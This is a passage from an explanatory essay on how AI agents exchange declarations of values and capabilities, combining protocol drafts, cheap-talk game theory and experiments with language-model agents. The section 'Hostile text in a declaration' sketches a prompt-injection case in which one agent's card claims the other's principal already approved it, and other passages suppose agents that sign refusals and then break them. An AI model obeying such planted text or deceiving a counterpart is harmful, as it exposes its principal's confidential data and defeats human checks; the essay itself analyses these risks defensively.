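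- A session receipt records what the two sides agreed.

The attestation can include a hash of the agent's system prompt, which matters because a falsehood may come from the principal rather than the model. If the hash changes between sessions, A knows that B's instructions have changed, but the hash alone doesn't reveal what they are.

After fetching each other's documents and checking the signatures, the agents exchange four messages. The initiator, which opens the exchange, sends a hello with references to its documents and the capabilities it wants. The other agent, the responder, sends an offer containing the terms on which the two manifests overlap. The initiator then accepts or makes a counter-proposal, and it may make at most two. Finally, the responder issues the receipt and both sides sign it. They may also publish it in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed.

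The whole handshake must finish within 30 seconds. Somoza estimates that it would take 0.5 to 1.5 seconds on a first meeting and 0.15 to 0.3 seconds once the documents are cached. At that speed, A and B could compare terms before nearly any joint task.

### The tighter bound wins

The offer follows a fixed rule, so any two correct programs should reach the same result. For lists, such as permitted actions, the agreement keeps only what appears on both. It takes the smaller of two numbers and, for settings that run from loose to strict, the stricter one. The one exception is preconditions, such as human approval, where both sides' requirements apply. If any list has no overlap, the whole capability is dropped.

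Somoza illustrates the rule with a request to read data:

| Term | Initiator requests | Responder offers | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read, list, search | Read, list | Read, list |
| Data | Public and internal datasets | Public datasets | Public datasets |
| Requests per minute | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Where data may be held | US, EU, Asia-Pacific | US, EU | US, EU |
| Effects | Read-only | Read-only | Read-only |
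| Calls to outside services | Listed destinations only | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Maximum cost | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

The responder is at least as strict as the initiator on every line, so the agreement is the same as the responder's offer. If the initiator had been willing to hold data only in the EU, that line would have read "EU", and the agreement would have combined terms from both.

Under this rule, the agreement contains only what both sides have explicitly offered, so an agent can't widen its access by leaving something out or by asking for more. In the records example, B would be the initiator and A the responder, and the agreement couldn't be looser than A's offer, however much B requested.

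But A can enforce only some of those terms by itself. The records are on A's systems, so A controls which of them it releases, how fast and for how long. B decides whether to keep copies, pass them to outside services or store them in the wrong country. The agreement lists both kinds of term in the same format, although the second kind is only a declaration by B.

The terms that A controls can still change its decision. Suppose A releases only a tenth of the records, and both its possible gain and its possible loss shrink to a tenth. The expected result is then 0.4*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6, exactly as before. Now suppose A instead removes the clients' names, which lowers its gain from the joint work from 4 to 3 but its loss from a sale from 6 to 1. It can expect

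3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1.

The threshold drops to 0.25. With *p* at 0.5, A gains 1 on average, so it should give access without learning anything about B's type. A narrower scope therefore helps when it cuts the possible loss by a larger proportion than it cuts the possible gain.

### Refusals, evidence and the draft's status

An ATN manifest lists refusals separately. If either side refuses something that matches a requested capability, ATN excludes that capability, even if the other terms allow it. Somoza reasons that agents have an incentive to advertise their abilities broadly, and that a signed refusal makes an agent accountable because violating it produces evidence against the agent.

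B would have trouble stating the refusal that A needs, though, because the initial list of refusal categories has none for reselling data. The list covers moving funds, processing personal identifiers, weapons, mass persuasion, content involving minors, and medical and legal advice. If B refused to process personal identifiers, it would probably lose access to the client records and therefore the joint work. The agent in a sample manifest refuses to write data to external systems, which is closer to what A needs. That refusal would cover uploading the records to a buyer, but arguably not letting the buyer log in to B's own system.

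Somoza's position on enforcement is "Evidence, Not Prevention". The protocol can't stop an agent from signing a refusal and then doing what it refused to do. But a published receipt, together with separate evidence of the act, could support a complaint, a lawsuit or a decision to revoke the agent's authorisation. For high-stakes work such as payments or clinical decisions, the draft requires additional controls to block forbidden acts while the agent runs.

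In the records example, the separate evidence is hard to get. The receipt would show that B had agreed to keep nothing, but it would do little to help A discover the sale, which B and the buyer both have reason to keep quiet about. The penalty B should face for a discovered breach is a matter for contracts.

ATN is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Anyone may submit one, and an individual's draft is not a standard and does not have the IETF's endorsement. The file name follows the convention of an IETF group called DMSC, but the group has not necessarily adopted the draft. Drafts are valid for at most six months. This version expired on 30 November 2026, though a newer one may have replaced it.

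It also reads like an early draft. When both agents are sensitive, each must present all four documents at the start, but one of them, the receipt, doesn't exist until the end. In the sample delegation chain, a department with authority to deploy agents and delegate to them passes on authority to read data. Taken literally, that chain would fail the draft's own test, because the department's authority doesn't include reading data. These mistakes are easy to fix, but two teams working from the current text might well build incompatible programs.

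### The three proposals compared

| | AAP | VCP | ATN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Value words, permitted and forbidden actions, when to ask a person | A constitution, plus preferences and current circumstances | Capabilities with limits, refusals, authority, software and model |
| Method of comparison | A program checks two cards for conflicts and gives a score | Services read the fields they support; short codes and hashes can be matched | A fixed rule keeps the overlap and the stricter limit |
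| Signed parts | None in the sample card; the hosted service adds signatures | The constitution bundle | All four documents and every message |
| Left unchecked | Whether the agent holds its values or acts on them | Whether the model loads and obeys the constitution | What the agent does after it signs |

ATN's approach seems the most useful of the three for the records example, mainly because A keeps control of part of the result. AAP's value words would suit open-ended work better. The two could also be used together, with a card to find conflicts between honest agents and a negotiated scope to limit the damage from dishonest ones.

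There is little evidence of adoption. Mnemom's AAP code has six stars on GitHub, which are roughly bookmarks from other users. Glama shows one star for the company's MCP server code. It also reports 99.9% uptime over 75 days, so the service runs, but uptime doesn't measure how many agents depend on it. Garden describes Mnemom's whole system as deployed.

VCP has software in Python and Rust, and a tool for agents that work in web browsers. The issuer and auditor named in its sample bundle are illustrative. Somoza has written a prototype of ATN and used it to complete a handshake between two synthetic agents, but says it is not ready for production and has not been audited for security. None of this shows agents from unrelated organisations comparing values before doing real work.

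### How honest comparisons fail

Two honest agents can still get the wrong answer from a comparison, most simply by using one word for two things, as A and B did with "client record". To prevent this, ATN requires each capability to point to a file that defines it and to include the file's hash. If the two hashes differ, the capabilities count as different and are excluded. A and B would then fail to agree instead of agreeing by mistake, which is the safer error, but they would also fail if their files differed only by a comma. The definitions for the draft's initial list of capabilities haven't been written yet, so for now every pair of agents would have to find a shared file elsewhere.

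*Mnemom*, a registry entry for Mnemom's server, lists a catalogue of about 25 defined values from which agents can build their cards. This common vocabulary ought to reduce misunderstandings between agents that use it, though the short definitions will leave many edge cases open.

Some values mean different things even when both sides share a definition. If A and B both declare "principal benefit", the first value on AAP's sample card, their declarations match even though their principals are different people. Selling the records earns B 8 instead of 4, so devotion to its principal's benefit gives B a reason to sell. The match therefore indicates a conflict of interest, but a program that counts matching words would count it as a sign of compatibility.

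Other values are too vague to conflict with anything. Hardly any agent would declare that it opposes transparency or harm prevention, so a match on these words gives A almost no information about B. A match on an unusual, specific rule, such as deleting all records within 24 hours, would give A more information if B is honest, because fewer agents would declare it by default.

Names of actions cause a similar problem when AAP checks a trace. A card may list an action with a description after a colon, such as "exec: execute shell commands", but the program matches only the name before the colon. If B's card permits "share: send summaries to the project team", any logged action called "share" will pass that check, whatever B shares and with whom. Likewise, if the card forbids "sell records", the check may miss an action that B logged as "license dataset". The similarity score might detect this,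 but a low score only produces a warning.

### Hostile text in a declaration

If A's language model reads B's card, B could use text in the card to manipulate the model. For example, B could write in the "reason" field that A's principal has already approved B and that no further checks are needed. Such an attack could affect more than the comparison, because the same model may have access to the client records.

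A valid signature offers no protection here. The guide to emem, a data service for agents, says that a signature identifies who wrote something but doesn't make it true or give the reader a reason to act on it. Somoza likewise assumes that attackers may publish correctly formed but malicious documents.

The three proposals differ in how much such text they allow. ATN mostly uses fixed terms and numbers, which code can compare without a language model, although its "purpose" field and the files that define capabilities could still contain prose. AAP's cards have free text in their reasons and action descriptions. VCP is the most exposed, because a constitution is meant for a model to read and follow. B can reasonably follow a constitution from its own operator, but A should never load B's constitution into its own model as instructions.

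The emem service avoids the problem for its factual data by having no free-text fields. A could do the same with declarations. Ordinary code would read B's card, discard everything except recognised terms and numbers, make the comparison, and pass only the result to the model. This would also discard the most informative declarations, which Edelman and colleagues favour, where an agent explains why it holds a value and what could override it. If A wants those explanations, it could have them read by a separate model that can neither access the records nor grant access to them. Hostile text might still mislead that model about B, but could not make it hand over any data.

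## What an unbacked declaration can tell the other side

An incompatible B can copy any card that a compatible B publishes, but it has a reason to do so only if it would gain from it. Economists have studied this incentive since the early 1980s in work on cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) describes as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable.

B's promise never to sell the records is still cheap talk if B signs it, because an incompatible B can sign as easily as a compatible one. If the signature exposed B to a penalty for breach, the promise would bind B and would no longer be cheap talk.

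An unbacked declaration can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that although the words themselves don't affect anyone's payoff, the listener's reaction does. A misinformed listener may do something that is bad for the speaker too, which gives even a ruthless speaker a reason to tell the truth. What A can learn from B's promise therefore depends on B's payoffs.

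### Both types of B give the same answer

In the records example, both types of B gain from access, so if the sentence "we keep records confidential" would get them in, both send it. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate after reading it is

*p* = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

This is the value A started with, and it is below the threshold of 0.6, so A declines. Economists call this outcome pooling because all types send the same message, and the receiver learns nothing from it.

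A better-worded message wouldn't help. Suppose some set of messages did persuade A to give access. Every B of either type would then send one of them, because any other message earns it nothing. Since half of all Bs are compatible, A's estimates after reading these messages would average 0.5, so at least one message would leave A's estimate below 0.6, where giving access is a mistake. So no such set can exist in equilibrium, and a compatible B loses 4 because an incompatible B would also say anything that might persuade A.

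In an example from Farrell and Rabin, changing one payoff determines whether an unbacked claim is informative. A company called Rayco has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. In one version, a low-ability Sally gets 0 from the demanding job, because it would stress her, and 1 from the undemanding one. She tells the truth, as does a high-ability Sally, so Rayco can believe either claim. In another version, the demanding job is better paid and hard to monitor, so a low-ability Sally gets 2 from it. Sally then claims high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

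The same change works in the records example. Suppose the Bs that can't keep records confidential are public bodies that have to publish all the data they hold, and the resulting complaints would make the job worth −1 to them. They would rather be turned away, so they admit the problem. A can then believe the Bs that promise confidentiality, and it averages 2 per meeting, as much as if it could see each B's type. The promise itself still doesn't affect B's payoff, and A still can't check it, but the Bs that can't keep it no longer want to make it.

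Talk can also help a group project go ahead. In Dean (2017), *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, several villagers each decide whether to go hunting. If they all go, each gets 1, and if anyone stays at home, the hunt fails. Each villager who goes loses an amount only that villager knows, between 0 and slightly more than 1. Without talk, the only equilibrium is that nobody hunts. With talk, villagers whose loss would be at most 1 say yes, and everyone hunts if everyone has said yes. A villager with a higher loss gains nothing from a false yes, because the hunt fails without that villager. With five villagers and losses of up to 1.1, the hunt goes ahead 62% of the time. Agents could use the same procedure for a project that needs all of them. It wouldn't work if one of them could benefit from the others' efforts while doing nothing, which is roughly B's position.

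### Babbling and silence

Even when the speaker has no reason to lie, the listener may ignore the message in equilibrium. If A ignores whatever B sends, B may as well send noise, and if B sends noise, A is right to ignore it. Every cheap-talk game has this "babbling" equilibrium.

Farrell and Rabin consider babbling absurd when the speaker has no incentive to lie. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a listener may disbelieve a message but will still understand it. Farrell and Rabin call this the rich-language assumption, and it is a stronger assumption for agents from different makers than for two people who speak English. For instance, when A and B used "client record" for different things, A misunderstood an honest message.

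Farrell and Rabin also argue that talk can reveal less than the incentives allow. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She gets 2 if Rayco hires her for the right task, 1 if it hires her for the wrong one, and 3 if it hires her as a manager who picks the task herself. If she had to name a task, she would name the right one. But she would rather not say, because without her information Rayco does best to make her a manager. The equilibrium in which she reveals the task survives only if the language has no way to say "no comment".

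That restriction would be silly in English, but a machine-readable card could easily have it. If a field accepts two values and the protocol rejects blanks, an agent in Sally's position has to reveal what it knows. Designers of such formats may therefore be able to get more information from an agent that prefers silence to the truth and the truth to a lie. This does not help with an incompatible B, which is willing to fill in the field falsely.

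### When a listener should believe a promise

Agent A can read agent B's declaration as a report about what B is like or as a promise about what B will do. Farrell and Rabin give two tests for whether A should believe it. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true, and only then. It is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to carry it out. The second test applies only to plans, because a trait such as the speaker's ability stays the same whatever the listener believes.

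Messages pass both tests when the speakers only need to coordinate. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together. They get 3 each if they meet at any one of three good restaurants, and 1 each if they meet at a worse one by the station. Susan names a good restaurant. She wants Roberto to believe her if, and only if, she plans to go there, and if he does believe her, she does best by going. Talk can also do better than a convention. If they customarily met at the station, they would find each other without talking but get only 1 each.

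The two driving models that pulled over to opposite sides for emergency vehicles had this kind of problem. The declaration "I pull over to the right" would have passed both tests, and it might have cleared the road if the receiving model could depart from its training.

Talk is less reliable when the agents want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Say two agents must use the same file format, and each gets a payoff of 2 from its own favourite, 1 from the other's, and 0 if the formats don't match. "I will use mine" passes both tests, but if both agents send it at the same time, they still haven't agreed on a format. Farrell found that in games like this, where neither side has a special role, talk improves coordination but can't make it perfect if the agents' preferences conflict even slightly.

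*Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) studies a version in which each player's preferences are private, and reaches a more optimistic result. In the equilibria that survive when players can keep talking and renegotiate, they always coordinate, and they choose the outcome both prefer whenever there is one. But they communicate only the order of their preferences, not the strength. This is likely because if claiming a strong preference helped an agent get its way, every agent would claim one. This is a problem for anyone designing declarations, because strength seems to be the part of a preference that cheap talk is worst at conveying.

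In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise fails both tests. Farrell and Rabin describe it as a joint project in which Susan and Roberto each choose high or low effort. Susan's payoff comes first:

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Susan: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **Susan: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan promises high effort. The promise isn't self-signalling, because she wants Roberto to work hard whatever she plans to do herself. It isn't self-committing either, because low effort earns her 1 more whether or not he believes her. Roberto would choose low effort even if he believed her. An incompatible B's promise of confidentiality fails in the same way. B wants A to believe the promise whether or not B plans to keep it, and once A has given access, B gains more by selling the records.

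### Aumann's objection

The hardest cases are promises that pass one test and fail the other. The game theorist Robert Aumann published the standard example in 1990, and Demichelis and Weibull (2008), in *Language, Meaning and Games*, retell it with players called Alice and Bob. Alice's payoff comes first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
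| **Alice plays safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Alice expects Bob to cooperate, she should cooperate too, since 9 is more than 8. If she expects him to play safe, so should she, since 7 is more than 0. Let *q* be the chance that Bob cooperates. Cooperation is better for Alice when

9*q* > 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* has to be above 7/8. She needs to be very sure of him.

A promise to cooperate is self-committing here, because Alice would want to keep it if she thought Bob believed it. But even if she secretly plans to play safe, she wants Bob to cooperate, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. Bob is in the same position, so Alice can work out that he would have promised to cooperate whatever he intended, and she learns nothing from his promise. Aumann concludes that if she would have played safe without an agreement, she should still play safe after making one.

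*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* gives an easy way to apply the self-signalling test, which is to check whether a player who had to take a particular action would want the other player to make the best response to it. If Alice had to play safe, Bob's best response would be to play safe as well, and she would rather he didn't. Changing a single payoff would make her promise to cooperate believable. If she got 6 instead of 8 when she played safe and Bob cooperated, she would want Bob to know that she was playing safe.

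Baliga and Morris (1998) proved in *Cheap Talk and Co-ordination with Payoff Uncertainty* that cheap talk can't add equilibrium outcomes when two players are trying to coordinate, if what each player wants the other to do doesn't depend on its own action or type. This is why talk fails in the records example, where B wants access whatever its type.

Aumann's game is troubling because Alice and Bob both like joint cooperation best. Two agents in their position who compared declarations would find that they shared a goal, but by Aumann's argument they would still have no reason to believe each other's promises.

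### Replies to Aumann

Farrell and Rabin see the force of the argument but suspect that talk would do a good deal to bring the players to cooperation anyway. Experiments have supported both sides: most people kept such promises in Charness (2000), *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, while agreements proved fragile in Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*

Charness also quotes Farrell's suggestion that the order of events matters. If Alice decides what to do before she chooses her message, Aumann's criticism is compelling. If she sends the message first, the criticism is less clearly compelling, because the promise may affect her decision. For AI agents, this seems to favour promises about a specific task over declarations of values. Training and the principal's instructions have largely settled an agent's values before it sends anything, so a declaration of values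 is closer to the case where Aumann's criticism is compelling.

Demichelis and Weibull reply that Aumann leaves out any dislike of lying. They assume a very weak one: players prefer honesty only when lying wouldn't earn them more. In a large population where everyone promises to cooperate and then plays safe, each player could earn the same 7 by honestly announcing "I will play safe", so even this slight preference ends the false promises. A small group can then say "I will cooperate" and mean it, and its members earn 9 with one another. The full proof also covers populations that notice the new message and punish it. In the long run, joint cooperation is the only stable outcome.

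The result is less robust than it looks, because it comes from a discontinuity in the players' preferences rather than from a small aversion to lying, as Heller (2013) shows in a comment on *Language, Meaning, and Games*. In Demichelis and Weibull's model, honesty matters to players only when their material payoffs are exactly tied, so even a tiny gain outweighs it. The result also doesn't carry over to the records example, where an incompatible B gains 8 by lying if A believes it, so a preference that only breaks ties wouldn't stop B.

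Jamison (2012), in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection*, lets the players talk for as long as they like and treats any self-committing announcement as credible. Each credible announcement slightly shifts what everyone expects. If the conversation settles down, it settles on an equilibrium, and players who talk sensibly reach an efficient one. Aumann objects that being self-committing isn't enough to make an announcement credible, so Jamison assumes the point in dispute.

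Aumann seems to be right about agents that have no attachment to honesty and know this about each other. The replies depend on agents having some attachment to honesty or taking credible-sounding words seriously. Whether either is true of language models is an empirical question.

### Closer interests allow finer statements

So far B has been one of two types, and A has either given access or declined, but often both are matters of degree. Let *t* be how carefully B handles confidential data, from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. B knows *t* and A doesn't. A chooses how much access to give, *y*, also from 0 to 1. A's ideal is *y* = *t*, which matches access to B's care. B's ideal is *y* = *t* + *b*, which is a bit more access than its care deserves. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between *y* and its ideal.

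This is the simplest version of a model from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The bias, *b*, measures how far apart the two sides are on what A should do with the information.

Exact honesty can't be an equilibrium. If A believed every number it received, B would report *t* + *b* and get exactly the access it wanted, and A would then have to stop believing the numbers. A vaguer message can work, though. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare derives the case with two messages, "low" for *t* below some cut *c* and "high" for *t* above it. A responds to each message with the middle of the range:

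low: *y* = *c*/2

high: *y* = (1 + *c*)/2

A B exactly at the cut must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise, some Bs near the cut would send the wrong one. Its ideal, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two levels of access:

*c* + *b* = ½[*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2]

*c* = ½ − 2*b*

When *b* is 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and A gives access of 0.15 if B says "low" or 0.65 if B says "high". If B's *t* is 0.25, it would like 0.35. The only way it can exaggerate is to say "high", but 0.65 is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so it tells the truth.

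With more messages, the same condition has to hold at every cut. If two neighbouring ranges had equal lengths, their midpoints would average out at the cut itself. The average has to be higher by *b*, so the upper midpoint must move up by 2*b*, which makes the upper range longer by 4*b*. Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *d*, they fill the whole scale when

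*Nd* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *d* must be positive, the largest possible number of messages is the largest *N* for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. For several values of *b*, that gives:

| Bias *b* | Most messages | Cuts | A's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | None | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 7 | Six, from 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.06 |

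(The typical error is the root mean square of the gap between *y* and *t*.)

Agents can tell each other about their values in fine detail only if they already agree closely on what should follow from a declaration. Otherwise they can manage at most a rough statement. A card might let B rate its own care to two decimal places, but if *b* is 0.1, a strategic B can credibly convey only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". Low claims are more precise than high ones because B has no reason to understate its care, while the high message has to be vague to discourage exaggeration.

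Less detailed equilibria also exist, including babbling. Crawford and Sobel show that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the most detailed equilibrium if they chose before B learned its type.

The model's biggest drawback for strangers is that it assumes A knows *b*. The lecture's example is a political adviser whose leanings everyone knows, so a decision-maker can discount for them. An agent that has just met B doesn't know how much more access B wants than B should have. A would already need to know something about B's interests to judge how precise a statement about B's values it can trust.

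### Agents that dislike lying

Lying may itself lower the payoff of an agent that its developers have trained to be honest. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such a loss to Crawford and Sobel's model. In the leading example, a B whose true level is *t* and who claims *m* loses *k*(*m* − *t*)², so big lies reduce its payoff far more than small ones. The loss can represent penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying evidence, or a plain aversion to lying, which most closely matches an honest disposition.

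Lying costs make B's claims informative in some cases where they would otherwise convey nothing. In Kartik's main class of equilibria, the claims carry information whenever *b* is less than *k* + 0.25, so a *k* of 0.1 raises the limit on *b* from 0.25 to 0.35. But the claims aren't truthful. Nearly all Bs at the lower levels exaggerate, though A can still work out their true level because each level makes a different claim. Bs at the higher levels run out of room to exaggerate, so their claims bunch together at the top of the scale.

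In the solution to Kartik's equations with *b* at 0.25 and *k* at 1, A can work out the true level of every B up to about 0.66 from its claim, while every B above that claims a perfect 1. A B whose true level is 0.30 claims 0.52. A knows the pattern and gives it access of 0.30, so B incurs the penalty for lying without deceiving A. B can't stop exaggerating, because if it claimed 0.30, A would take its true level to be 0.13.

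If most agents inflate their claims and A discounts accordingly, a strictly truthful B gets less access than it deserves, unless A can tell that B is unusually honest. Raising *k* brings the claims closer to the truth, and as *k* goes to infinity the model approaches verifiable disclosure, where agents can withhold information but can't lie. At any finite *k*, though, A still can't tell apart the Bs at the very top.

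In the original records example, lying costs have a simpler effect. Suppose that a share *h* of incompatible Bs won't lie at any price and admit that they sell records. The others promise confidentiality, as do all the compatible Bs. After reading the promise, A's estimate is

*p* = 0.5 / [0.5 + 0.5(1 − *h*)] = 1/(2 − *h*).

This is above 0.6 when *h* is more than one third, so A should act on an unbacked promise even if only slightly more than a third of incompatible agents refuse to lie. Many of the agents A admits will still sell the records. When *h* is one half, for example, a third of them will.

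A case doesn't count towards that third just because the model is honest, since the principal can lie to its own agent, as the dishonest one did in Chugh and colleagues' scheduling experiment. If B's principal falsely tells B that the records will stay confidential, B can sincerely promise this, however unwilling it is to lie. So *h* has to be the share of incompatible cases in which neither the agent nor its principal is willing to deceive.

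### Secret handshakes and mimics

Cooperative agents might also try to recognise one another by a signal that others don't use. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, imagined a population stuck in a poor equilibrium. A few mutants then arrive who can send a signal, the "secret handshake", at no loss to themselves. They cooperate with anyone who gives the signal and treat everyone else as the rest of the population does. They spread because they do better with each other and no worse against outsiders.

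The handshakers' lasting success depends on how well a mimic can do. In Aumann's game, members of a population that plays safe get 7 each per meeting, while two handshakers who meet get 9 each. A mimic that gives the signal and then plays safe against a handshaker gets only 8, less than the 9 it would get by cooperating, so the handshake survives.

In the prisoner's dilemma it does pay. Suppose everyone chooses low effort and earns 6. Handshakers earn 7 with each other, but a mimic that gives the signal and chooses low effort earns 8 from a handshaker and leaves it with 5. If handshakers make up a share *s* of the population and mimics a share *m*, their average payoffs are:

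Handshakers: 6 + *s* − *m*

Mimics: 6 + 2*s*

The mimics do better as long as there is anyone left to exploit. This is why Robson found that the handshake could achieve cooperation only temporarily in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Wiseman and Yilankaya follow the process further in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, using a signal that can reduce the sender's payoff. Handshakers invade a population of defectors, and mimics then invade the handshakers. Cooperation can return if a new handshake appears. In the published version, they show that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time even as mutations become extremely rare.

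For AI agents, a handshake could be an unusual phrase in a card or a rarely used field that careful developers happen to fill in. At first it might identify compatible agents. But an incompatible B would gain 8 by copying it, and software can copy a line of text almost instantly, so a public signal probably wouldn't stay reliable for long. A could agree on a private signal with its usual partners, but a compatible stranger wouldn't know it.

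## How far messages have predicted conduct

In theory, a receiver should believe an unbacked message when the sender would lose by lying, and discount it when the sender would gain. The evidence comes from online sellers, language-model agents, laboratory experiments with people, and an early attempt to give websites machine-readable privacy policies. It mostly fits this rule, although language models also behave in ways the theory doesn't predict.

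### Sellers who would lose by lying

Some eBay sellers list an item at a fixed price and invite buyers to offer less. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, studied millions of these negotiations. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers that were 8–12% lower but were 15–25% more likely to sell. Backus and colleagues argue that a round price is cheap talk, a signal that the seller would take less to get a sale. Earlier researchers had taken the low offers as a sign that round prices are a mistake.

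Buyers can believe the signal because many sellers would lose by sending it. Suppose that a precise price leads to a sale at $90 half of the time, and a round price leads to a sale at $81 in 60% of cases. (These figures are invented, but the differences between them are in line with the study.) If the unsold item is worth *v* to the seller, the seller can expect:

Precise price: 0.5 × 90 + 0.5*v* = 45 + 0.5*v*

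Round price: 0.6 × 81 + 0.4*v* = 48.6 + 0.4*v*

The round price is better only if *v* is less than $36. A seller who values the item at more than that does better by looking patient, just as Sally did better by admitting her low ability when the demanding job would have stressed her.

Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, describe three tests of this explanation. First, there has to be a trade-off, or every seller would make the same choice. Round prices bring lower offers but a better chance of a sale. Second, different sellers have to send different signals. They seem to, because sellers with round prices were much more likely to accept an equally generous offer. Third, buyers have to notice the signal. The evidence for this is less direct, but buyers clicked on round-priced items more often in search results. A declared value that every agent puts on its card,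 whatever its conduct, would fail the second test.

Ordinary messages helped too. eBay's German site began letting people attach text to their offers in May 2016, and the chance of a deal rose by 7% among bargainers who chose to send a message. The effect built up over four weeks as sellers learned what to write. Experienced sellers were polite without gushing, and they pointed out fees that a buyer might not expect, which a seller has little to gain from hiding because the buyer will soon discover them.

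### Sharing how a choice would change

In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) propose that agents share "sensitivities", statements of how their decisions would change if conditions changed. In a supply chain, for example, an agent might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%.

In each round, an agent reads its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities, then makes its own decision and writes its sensitivity. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities into a few shared variables, such as a target inventory, that the agent uses in its next decision. If the group needs a single answer, the protocol takes the median of the agents' positions, so one extreme position can't move the result far.

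Chopra and colleagues compared this with agents that shared their decisions and reasons but not their sensitivities. Chopra (2026) later repeated the comparison in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, with six agents that each tried to catch as many fish as possible from a shared sea.

| Task | Decisions and reasons only | With sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain: total cost | $7,300 | $4,251 |
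| Film outing: agreement among 20 agents | 35% at most | 70–75% |
| Shared fishery: fish population after the early collapse | 29 | 701 |

In the fishery, both groups overfished at first and drove the fish population from about 2,500 to below 200. Then only the agents with sensitivities cut back at about the same time, which let the fish recover. Those agents also earned more in total, $44,100 compared with $25,324 for the other group.

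Some of the gain may come from the protocol's shared variables rather than from anything the agents learned about each other. In the 2025 version of the fishing task, those variables were "sustainable quotas", a strong hint about what to do. The 2025 tests also used one small model, Claude 3 Haiku, with three to five trials of each set-up.

The protocol assumes that agents report their sensitivities honestly, and Chopra and colleagues leave false reports to future work. Chopra writes that sensitivities are "not commitments or promises". Agents have little reason to mislead each other in the supply chain, but in the fishery an agent could gain by signalling restraint, waiting for the others to hold back and then sending out all its boats.

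In the records example, B's sensitivity would be the price at which it would sell. A would learn a lot from an honest answer, but an incompatible B has a strong incentive to give a false one.

### Short messages in repeated games

When two agents will meet again, a cheated partner can retaliate, so each agent has less to gain by breaking a promise. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of a game, with or without a one-sentence message from each agent before every round. They ran 19,200 pairs on four small open models: Qwen 2.5, Granite 3.3, Gemma 2 and Falcon 3.

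The games were the prisoner's dilemma and three others. In Snowdrift, each agent would rather leave the work to its partner but will do it alone if the partner won't. In Stag Hunt, cooperating is best if the partner cooperates too, and playing safe is best otherwise. In Harmony, cooperating is always best.

The main measure was how often an agent switched to a different action from one round to the next. Messages cut this from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. An agent could also be stable by refusing to cooperate every time, but this isn't what usually happened:

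| Game | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 72% |
| Snowdrift | 48% | 75% |
| Stag Hunt | 56% | 83% |
| Harmony | 58% | 83% |

These results imply that, in the prisoner's dilemma, agents that cooperated had a partner that also cooperated 72% of the time without messages and 88% of the time with them.

The rate of joint cooperation in the Stag Hunt rose by 27 percentage points with promises, although by Aumann's argument they should have had no effect. The result bears on his objection because the game has the same structure as his example.

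Nearly all of that rise came from Qwen and Granite, which behaved strangely without messages. About 92% of Qwen agents changed their action every round, even in Harmony, where there is never a reason to stop cooperating. Gemma and Falcon already cooperated about 90% of the time in Stag Hunt, and messages barely changed that. The messages therefore seem to have worked more by stopping odd behavior in two models than by creating trust.

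A follow-up test by Lorè and colleagues supports this reading. They replayed the agents' decisions with other text in place of the partner's message. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. A few irrelevant sentences, such as "The sky is blue", reduced it by 7.4 points when the prompt labelled them as unrelated text. When the prompt presented the same sentences as the partner's message, switching rose by 8.2 points. So the content of a partner's message affected Qwen's decisions, but much of the benefit came from having any text at all.

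These figures measure how agents acted, but not whether their actions matched their messages. Two agents could cooperate more often after exchanging messages and still break many of their promises.

### Words, numbers and noise

The effect of messages also depends heavily on the model. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) ran 26,880 games with four other models and told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish. Depending on the game, the agents could exchange English sentences, exchange lists of ten numbers, receive random numbers from a program, or not communicate at all.

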